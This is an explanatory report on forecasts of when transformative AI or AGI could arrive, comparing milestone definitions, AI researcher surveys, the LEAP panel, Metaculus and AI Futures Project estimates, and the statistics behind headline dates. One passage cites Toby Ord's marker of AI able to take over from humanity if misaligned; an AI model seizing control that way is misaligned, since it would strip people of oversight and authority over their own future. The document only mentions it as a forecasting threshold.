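# When transformative AI could arrive: expert estimates and the timelines used for planning in AI safety

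## What exactly do forecasts of transformative AI predict?

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as being able to do most human jobs or changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company leaders and AI safety specialists all publish timelines. The years by which they think the milestone will more likely than not be reached range from 2027 to the middle of the century and later. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how fast the technology will improve, and partly because they use similar names for different milestones.

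The most common term in these forecasts is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that *Nature* had just published an argument that the best current systems already count as AGI. Ord would set the bar a little higher but grants that this is debatable. He compares the term to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside it, but once they are walking through thickening mist, they cannot tell where it began. To predict a year for AGI, forecasters have to choose a specific threshold, and they have chosen very different ones.

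### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) described a habit of asking how large the effects of any charitable cause could conceivably be, and whether they could compare with the most significant developments in history, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as one of those revolutions.

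Readers tended to underestimate how large a change "transformative" meant. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. In his charts, the change that followed the original industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

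Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which a system can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It could be a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly.

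None of these requires a machine with the full range of human abilities. A system that could only read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments would qualify if it sped up technological progress enough. Karnofsky therefore meant the term to be mostly broader than AGI.

It is less clear which moment a date for transformative AI refers to. The rough definition describes an effect on the world, while the tests for scientific work and jobs describe what a system can do. Muehlhauser explained that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the whole effect to be visible by the forecast date, only that it might be more or less locked in by then.

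Ord chose his own thresholds to mark when AI would seriously disrupt existing plans. He gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its goals conflicted with what people want), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He offers them as rough markers of the same upheaval, but they could arrive at different times. AI might be able to take over, or double the rate of technological progress, while most people still have jobs.

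### The milestones that forecasters use

Most published forecasts concern something narrower than transformative AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, used two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines could do every task without human help, and do it better and at lower cost than people. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, respondents were to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. The median dates for the two milestones were roughly 70 years apart, even though the definitions sound almost identical. The older survey that Karnofsky relied on in 2016 set a far lower bar for HLMI, defining it as a system able to do most professions as well as a typical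 human.

A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders covered a slightly weaker form of full automation, labelled AGI. Machines would need to be able to fill more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, again better and more cheaply than people.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for the panel as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. A footnote to the same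 article instead defines AGI by "top human performance" and omits the cost limit.

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) is a question on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, and about 1,800 people have answered it. To count as AGI, a system must pass a very demanding Turing test (holding a conversation that judges cannot tell from a human's), assemble a complicated model car, and reach set scores on a test of expert knowledge and a test of programming. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this definition overly stringent because it includes robotics. The definition is lax in another respect, since a system could pass all four tests without being able to hold down a job.

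The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely given up on the word AGI and forecasts a sequence of more specific milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, place this at the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
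- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding, it needs what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** This is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

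AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines these milestones more precisely for use in its calculations. An Automated Coder must match what all the company's human coders could produce without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power. A SAR must do the same and also supply the research taste, using another 1%. A TED-AI must be able to automate 95% of American remote jobs after three months' preparation with the resources of a large technology company. It need not do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

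These details would matter a lot for a system that could do every desk job as well as the leading human experts, but had no robot body and cost ten times as much to run as the wage of the person it would replace.

| Milestone | Does physical work count? | Cost condition | Feasibility or use? | Does the imagined system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes | Cheaper than human workers | Feasibility | No: no body, too expensive |
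| Full automation of labour | Yes | Cheaper than human workers | Feasibility | No: no body, too expensive |
| LEAP panel's AGI | No | At most five times the cost of human labour | Must be on sale; wide use not required | No: too expensive |
| Safety leaders' AGI (2026) | Yes | Cheaper than human workers | Feasibility | No: no body, too expensive |
| Metaculus's AGI | Yes, in the model-car test | None | Someone must build, test and announce it | No: no body |
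| Automated Coder | No | Must run on 5% of the company's computing power | Feasibility; no lay-offs required | Depends on the computing power it needs |
| SAR | No | As for Automated Coder, plus 1% for research taste | Feasibility; no lay-offs required | Depends on the computing power it needs |
| TED-AI | No | None in the plain definition; a computing limit in the model | Feasibility | Yes by the plain definition |

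A machine with no robot body that outperforms nearly every lawyer, programmer and analyst, but is not for sale and costs more than five times a human wage to run, would not meet any of the three definitions of AGI in the table. If its running cost fell to five times a wage and its owner put it on sale, it would meet the LEAP panel's definition. It would not meet the definition in the safety leaders' survey at any price, because it could not do manual jobs, which make up well over a tenth of the economy. If it had a capable robot body and its price stayed the same, it would meet only the Metaculus definition.

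The Automated Coder and SAR entries depend on computing power because the AI Futures Project does not compare costs with wages. Suppose an AI company pays its software engineers $500 million a year, and a system that replaces them one for one would use $5 billion worth of computing a year. That system would be within the 5% limit only if the company's total computing were worth at least $100 billion a year.

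The system could still count as transformative. It fails Karnofsky's test for jobs, which requires costs close to those of human labour. It would also hardly make half of humanity unemployable, since few firms would pay ten times the going rate for a bookkeeper. But his test for scientific work has no price limit, and a company might pay that much for first-rate research it could not otherwise get. On these definitions, transformative AI could come before AGI.

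Feasibility is also different from adoption. A feasibility milestone is reached when machines could do the work, even if no employer uses them yet, so HLMI could arrive in a year of full employment. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", though they suspect that some people still read adoption into the question about occupations. Mass unemployability, one of Ord's markers, could come only after employers had widely adopted the technology, so a forecast of it has to allow years for the technology to spread through the economy.

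### What a single date stands for

A forecaster who names a year usually has a spread of probabilities in mind. The median date is the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. The 80% interval runs from the year by which that chance is 10% to the year by which it is 90%.

Ord uses as an example the distribution for TED-AI that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027* with a reputation for expecting powerful AI soon, published in early 2026. The mode, or single most likely year, was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. People who hear only "2030" will probably picture a range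 like 2029 to 2031, which leaves out most of the forecast.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, January 2026) objected that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared the group's old modal year with a newer figure based on median assumptions. In a distribution with a long tail of later years, the mode comes well before the median, so the comparison exaggerated how much the group's forecast had changed. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

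Timeline distributions nearly always have a long tail toward later dates, and simple arithmetic explains much of it. Suppose the remaining progress would take four years at today's pace. If the pace doubles, it will take two years. If the pace halves, it will take eight, and at a tenth of today's pace it will take forty. Faster progress can shorten the wait by less than four years, but slower progress can lengthen it by any amount. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, gave Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

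Progress could be slow for several reasons. The AI Futures Project says that limits on chip production, investment or energy could slow the growth in computing power. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that current methods lack something important, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. The group's model relied most heavily on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, but he was unsure whether full automation of coding would require a system that handles month-long tasks or century-long ones. He therefore kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides.

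The spread of answers within a group measures how much its members disagree, not how uncertain each of them is. If most members of a panel give medians between 2030 and 2040, each member's own 80% interval may be several times as wide as that range.

Some forecasts are also conditional, meaning that they assume some other event happens. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. That date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel recognises no AGI this century. When this is included, the chance of recognition by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The unconditional median, which does not assume that the panel recognises AGI this century, falls where the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, which puts the unconditional median somewhere in the late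 2050s. This is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions as if one person had given both.

Some forecasts also assume that nothing will seriously interrupt progress, a condition that is easier to overlook. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption when dating HLMI, but not when dating full automation of labour. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo among them, moved their forecasts much earlier. They now expect a SAR in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their date for a SAR assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so if governments or companies agreed to a long pause, a later arrival would not show that the forecast was wrong.

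## What have surveys of AI researchers found?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Taken together, the 2,778 researchers who answered in 2023 gave a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methods that the 2024 results were coming soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from early 2026, still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

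Those answers are three years old and predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. There are signs that researchers' attitudes have changed since. University College London polled more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, mostly about the technology's effects on society, and 54% saw more benefits than risks (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 which pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, only 35% chose a slower one. The questions and samples differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but it would be rash to assume that researchers would still answer 2047.

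### The surveys from 2016 to 2023

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which went to 1,634 people who had published at the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The 352 who replied gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with undergraduate degrees from North America expected it in 74 years. Seniority and number of citations did not predict the answers.

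Two other groups ran surveys before AI Impacts repeated its own. In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people attending three AI conferences what share of all paid human tasks machines could do, and by when. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences as in 2016, and 524 took part. They used a less demanding definition of HLMI, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast still didn't reach a 50% chance until 2060.

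AI Impacts kept its own wording almost unchanged, so its surveys are the best record of how opinion has moved.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median date for HLMI barely changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. A change in the sample doesn't explain this shift. AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals in 2023 instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two, who made up 58% of the total, held very similar opinions to the full sample. ChatGPT came out between the 2023 survey and the previous one, and seems the most likely cause.

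Forecasts for particular abilities moved much less. Both surveys asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. On average, the expected date came forward by one year. Some of the difference from HLMI is arithmetic, since a task that is eight years away cannot come forward by thirteen. But the date moved later for 11 of the 32 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a general belief that AI had sped up. Respondents seem to have changed their views about HLMI more than about the abilities leading up to it.

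### How individual answers become one date

No respondent drew a probability curve, and few would have named 2047. The date comes from a calculation:

1. Each respondent gives three points, each of which pairs a year with a probability. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, receive the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and say how many years it will take to reach each (the "fixed-probabilities" format). The other half receive three dates, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and give a probability for each (the "fixed-years" format).
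2. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that set the shape and the time scale. A computer picks the curve with the smallest total squared distance, measured in probability, from the three points.
3. For every future year, the analysts take the mean of all the respondents' curves. If F₁(t) to Fₙ(t) are the individual curves, the combined one is F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n. The median date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5.

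In the fixed-probabilities format, for example, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve can pass very close to all three points. It fits other sets of answers badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points.

A few enormous answers make the mean useless. When respondents estimated how many years it would take for full automation of labour to become 50% likely, the median was 70 and the mean was about 784,000.

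In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 responses to see how much each of these choices mattered. Some of the individual fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Most of the fits were good enough, though, and replacing the gamma distribution with curves that pass exactly through all three points hardly changed the combined forecast.

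Using the mean had a larger effect. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%. The mean is 40% but the median is only 20%, because the one high estimate raises the mean without changing the median. In the real data, a minority who expect HLMI early raise the mean for near dates, and a minority who expect it very late lower the mean for later dates. The combined forecast therefore starts lower, rises faster and ends higher when it uses the median. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was the better choice and used it largely for convenience.

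Adamczewski found that respondents were split on full automation of labour. One large cluster put the probability of it happening by 2080 or 2100 near zero, and another put it near 100%. The mean probability is about 50% around those dates, but few respondents gave an estimate close to that.

Adamczewski's most consequential step was to combine the answers about HLMI and full automation, with equal weight, on the grounds that both questions describe the same event.

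| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110 for full automation, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The same answers can thus produce a headline date of 2047 or 2073. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that merging the questions was an improvement. If the respondents understood them as two different events, 2073 is a blend of two forecasts and not an estimate for either event. But the usual practice of reporting only the date for HLMI has its own bias. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for either milestone, and six of those gave only the date for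 HLMI, while one gave both.

Adamczewski also emphasized how much the researchers disagree. In the merged data, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048. The researchers seem to underestimate this disagreement. When AI Impacts asked how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

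The format of the question affects the result about as much as any later step in the analysis. Respondents who named years for given probabilities produced a median date for HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for given years produced one 34 years away. Both formats measure the same probability curve, and respondents were assigned to one at random. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found the same effect, and nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts. AI Impacts weights them equally, so the published figure of 24 years combines two quite different answers.

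### Why do jobs come seventy years after tasks?

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is even larger, exceeding sixty years in all three published surveys. The HLMI question was about "every task" and the full automation question was about every occupation, but both concerned what machines could do, whether or not employers used them. Since jobs are made up of tasks, machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, or nearly every job.

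The two questions went to different people, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. In 2023, 1,714 respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive and 774 estimated when full automation would. AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the second group was not made up of gloomier or more cautious researchers. The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the curve-fitting did not create it. Among those who named years, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years and of full automation in 70. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. The cause must lie in how people understood or approached the questions.

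One difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who feared a world war or a collapse of research funding might well have given later dates for full automation as a result. On average, respondents in the fixed-years format put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 35% and the chance of full automation at 12%. For disruption to explain the whole gap, they would have to believe that if HLMI were otherwise going to arrive within 20 years, there would be about a two-thirds chance of disruption preventing it. That would be extraordinarily pessimistic, so disruption could account for some of the gap but probably not for most of it.

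Another possibility is that respondents may have thought of jobs that need hands or a human presence, such as plumber or priest, when asked about occupations, and of something more like office work when asked about tasks. Their answers to an earlier question are evidence against this. Before estimating the date of full automation, they had to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues sorted these suggestions into the categories of a standard occupational database. Computing and mathematics, which covers jobs similar to the respondents' own, had the most suggestions, with 91. The sciences had 77, healthcare 56, management 49, and arts, entertainment and sport 39.

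The 2016 results show the same thing more clearly, because that survey also asked about four individual occupations. Respondents who had studied in North America expected HLMI in 74 years, but they expected machines to be able to replace surgeons in 41 years and AI researchers in 124. Asking about an occupation therefore did not always produce a late date, even for surgery, which requires manual and interpersonal skill. The date for AI researchers was 50 years after the date for HLMI, although HLMI by definition covers every task in AI research. Respondents from Asia put the automation of AI researchers five years after the automation of all occupations, which is impossible because AI research is an occupation. In later surveys the date for AI researchers moved earlier, so the contrast may have shrunk.

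This pattern is consistent with respondents reading "every task" more loosely than "all occupations". When dating HLMI, they may picture a machine that does most of what people do and forget the hardest intellectual work. Respondents who date full automation have just been prompted to think about the job likely to be automated last. Such a difference could matter a lot, since in Gruetzemacher's survey, moving from 90% of tasks to 99% doubled the expected wait from 25 years to 50. Going from 99% to 100% could easily add decades more.

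The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Everyone who estimated a date for full automation was first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and a job they suggested would be automated last. Nobody was asked about full automation without these earlier questions, so the existing data cannot separate their effect from that of the wording. A future survey could do so fairly easily by giving the earlier questions to only a random half of each group.

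Testing the questions before the survey led Grace and colleagues to suspect that some people estimated when AI would be adopted instead of when it would be feasible. The published answers cannot show how many did so. The mistake is evidently easy to make, because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the 2116 estimate as requiring "economic deployment", which the question expressly excluded. Specialists with time to check misread the milestone, so hurried respondents probably did too.

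Inattention alone is a weaker explanation. Careless answers would make both sets of forecasts noisier, but they would not make the occupation dates consistently later across surveys unless something in the questions biased careless respondents in that direction. Inattention probably matters because it lets small differences in wording have large effects.

Another result suggests that the HLMI date fits what researchers believe about their own work better than the full automation date does. AI Impacts asked them how far their area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they entered it. If progress continued at the same average rate, the median respondent's area would get there in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This extrapolation is crude, though, and treats each area separately. Machines could match people in vision,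 language and robotics separately and still be unable to do work that combines them, such as running a hospital.

### Doubts about current methods

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main professional societies, published a survey that people often cite as evidence against early dates for transformative AI. In the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey had 475 respondents, far fewer than AI Impacts had in 2023.

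The result concerns a method and doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive. A researcher who thinks current approaches lack something essential would give the same answer whether they expected someone to find it in three years or in fifty. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, had doubts of this kind, but his median estimate for the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2030.

The phrase "scaling up current approaches" is also ambiguous. Developers change their methods as they make their systems larger, and respondents may have disagreed about how much change makes an approach new. If AGI came from a descendant of today's language models with a new way of remembering what it learns, both sides could say they had been right. The finding is still evidence against forecasts that assume larger models alone will be enough. But it does little to help someone choose between 2035 and 2060 without an estimate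 of how long the missing ideas will take to develop.

### Who answers, and how good are their guesses?

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the results, and a commenter on the post objected that researchers who are not worried about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part because, he said, many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

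AI Impacts had tried to prevent this sort of selection. It described the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", and offered payment to attract people with no particular interest in the topic. Grace reports in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and that 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end, so the questions drove few people away. These figures are weaker evidence about those who ignored the invitation, some of whom may have recognised the organisers and guessed what the questions would be about. By comparison, Grace gives the response rate of the University College London poll as 4%.

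Most of the argument about non-response concerns the survey's questions on human extinction, and its effect on the dates is unclear. If researchers who find talk of AI catastrophe silly were less likely to respond, and they also expect human-level AI to be far away, the true median is later than 2047. The one measured bias that clearly affects the dates runs the other way. Researchers who had studied in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the rest. Even if they made up half of those invited, correcting for this would make the combined date only about a year earlier.

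Other checks on the samples are fairly reassuring. In 2016 the organisers looked up the public profiles of about 400 researchers who had not replied and found that they differed only slightly from respondents in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. Non-respondents could still hold different opinions from respondents with similar careers, but the resulting bias would have to be severe to shift the median as much as the question's format does.

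Enthusiasts did not dominate the sample either, since only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said that they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. This lessens the concern about bias, but it is also a reason to doubt the quality of the forecasts, because most respondents had given the question limited thought. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told participants that it would take around 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses".

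Knowing how to build AI systems is also a different skill from forecasting. Researchers know which problems remain hard and which have recently been solved, and they may hear about promising methods first. But a date for HLMI also depends on investment, chip supply, regulation and the cost of human labour, and a specialist in computer vision may know no more about these than a layperson. The paper on the 2016 survey cites a long-running study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. It gives two reasons why AI researchers might do better: progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular, and the average of many guesses is usually more accurate than a typical individual guess.

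Averaging forecasts helps most when people err in different directions, because their errors cancel. If a question format leads nearly everyone to give later dates, adding respondents won't remove the error. The sample grew almost eightfold between 2016 and 2023, which made the average more precise, but forecasts still differed between question formats and between tasks and jobs.

In the *FAQ*, Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable, but argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future of AI, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the decision-makers' own unstated guesses. For such decisions, the date by which the forecast gives a 10% chance may be as useful as the median. In 2023, the combined forecast of a large part of the field gave a 10% chance that by 2027 machines would be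 able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

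## What do forecasting panels and prediction platforms expect?

AI Impacts paid its respondents the same however accurate their forecasts were, and its surveys came a year or more apart. Forecasting panels and prediction platforms try to get better answers by going back to the same people and rewarding accuracy. Their forecasts still differ widely. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was that AGI would arrive in November 2030. In spring 2026, the answers of experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) implied a median of about 2057.

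### Who is on the LEAP panel?

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey its members every month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they recruited well beyond computer science. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The recruiters drew on lists of highly cited researchers, people with top-rated conference papers, contributors to leading AI models and think-tank staff, and let invitees recommend others. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

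Each of the panel's surveys has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on them, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes under scoring rules that pay the most when people report their true beliefs. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 towards the project. The prizes can do little to improve forecasts about 2050, though, because no one will know for decades which forecasts were right.

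The workload may have discouraged people from taking part. Of the roughly 4,000 people eventually on the recruiters' lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey, about half the response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The other 59 experts presumably joined through recommendations.

Those who joined also differed from those who didn't. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents, compared with 14% of invitees, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they will do the most good and has many members working on AI risk. Employees of the leading AI labs were under-represented, making up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. When the researchers weighted the responses to match the invitees on these characteristics and several others, such as age and experience, the combined forecasts hardly changed. This is reassuring, but weighting can't correct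 for differences that nobody recorded. For example, if sceptical economists were more likely to ignore the invitation, giving more weight to the economists who accepted may not make up for their absence.

### The panel's dates for AGI

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date for that agreement was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039. It also reports that superforecasters gave the same 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median date of 2047.

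Multiplying each of the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives the overall chance.

| By | Chance, if the panel recognises AGI before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The 2057 date comes from drawing a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The chance takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and 15 years to go from 50% to 75%, so the curve seems to be flattening and the true crossing may be slightly earlier. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance by 2047.

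Combining the median answers to two separate questions can go badly wrong, though. Imagine a panel of three:

- Ana gives a 95% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 90% chance that it comes by 2050.
- Ben gives 80% and 20%.
- Chloe gives 30% and 50%.

The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 86%, 16% and 15%, so the true median is 16%. If Ben and Chloe swapped their second answers, the true median would be exactly 40%. Multiplying the medians gives the true median when the people who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest. That seems plausible for the real panel, but it can't be confirmed from the published medians.

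The forecasts also depend on when people will agree that AGI has arrived. A panellist who expects AGI in 2045, but thinks people will then argue for five years over whether it counts, should answer 2050.

### Rising expectations of AI's impact

Wave 8 was the first to repeat an earlier question, which was about AI's impact on society by 2040 rather than the date of AGI. Panellists used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for technologies of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans.

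Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, asking the same people again helps separate real changes of mind from noise. The change here was real but modest. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

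Superforecasters changed their minds the most. In 2025, the level they most often rated most likely was "technology of the decade", and by 2026 it was "technology of the century". They initially expected slightly less progress than the experts, but in Wave 8 they gave an earlier date for AGI than the experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts' date.

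The impact question comes closer than the AGI question to asking about transformative AI. On average, experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, for a total chance of 35% that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the difference comes from the method, since the 35% is an average, which a minority of high answers can raise, and the 20% comes from medians. But the two answers are compatible, because AI could transform the economy while still falling short of a top professional in a few occupations.

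Experts might well give earlier dates today. In Wave 8, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that three days before the survey closed, the evaluator METR estimated that length at 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The next two waves covered AI's risks and benefits, not the date of AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

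### The dispute over the 23% figure

LEAP's panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. LEAP's first report, in November 2025, presented 23% as the average expert's estimate of the chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario, and 28% as the estimate for the slow one.

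The question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, so the experts had not given those probabilities. As the pseudonymous blogger titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a prediction that a candidate will get 45% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 45% chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

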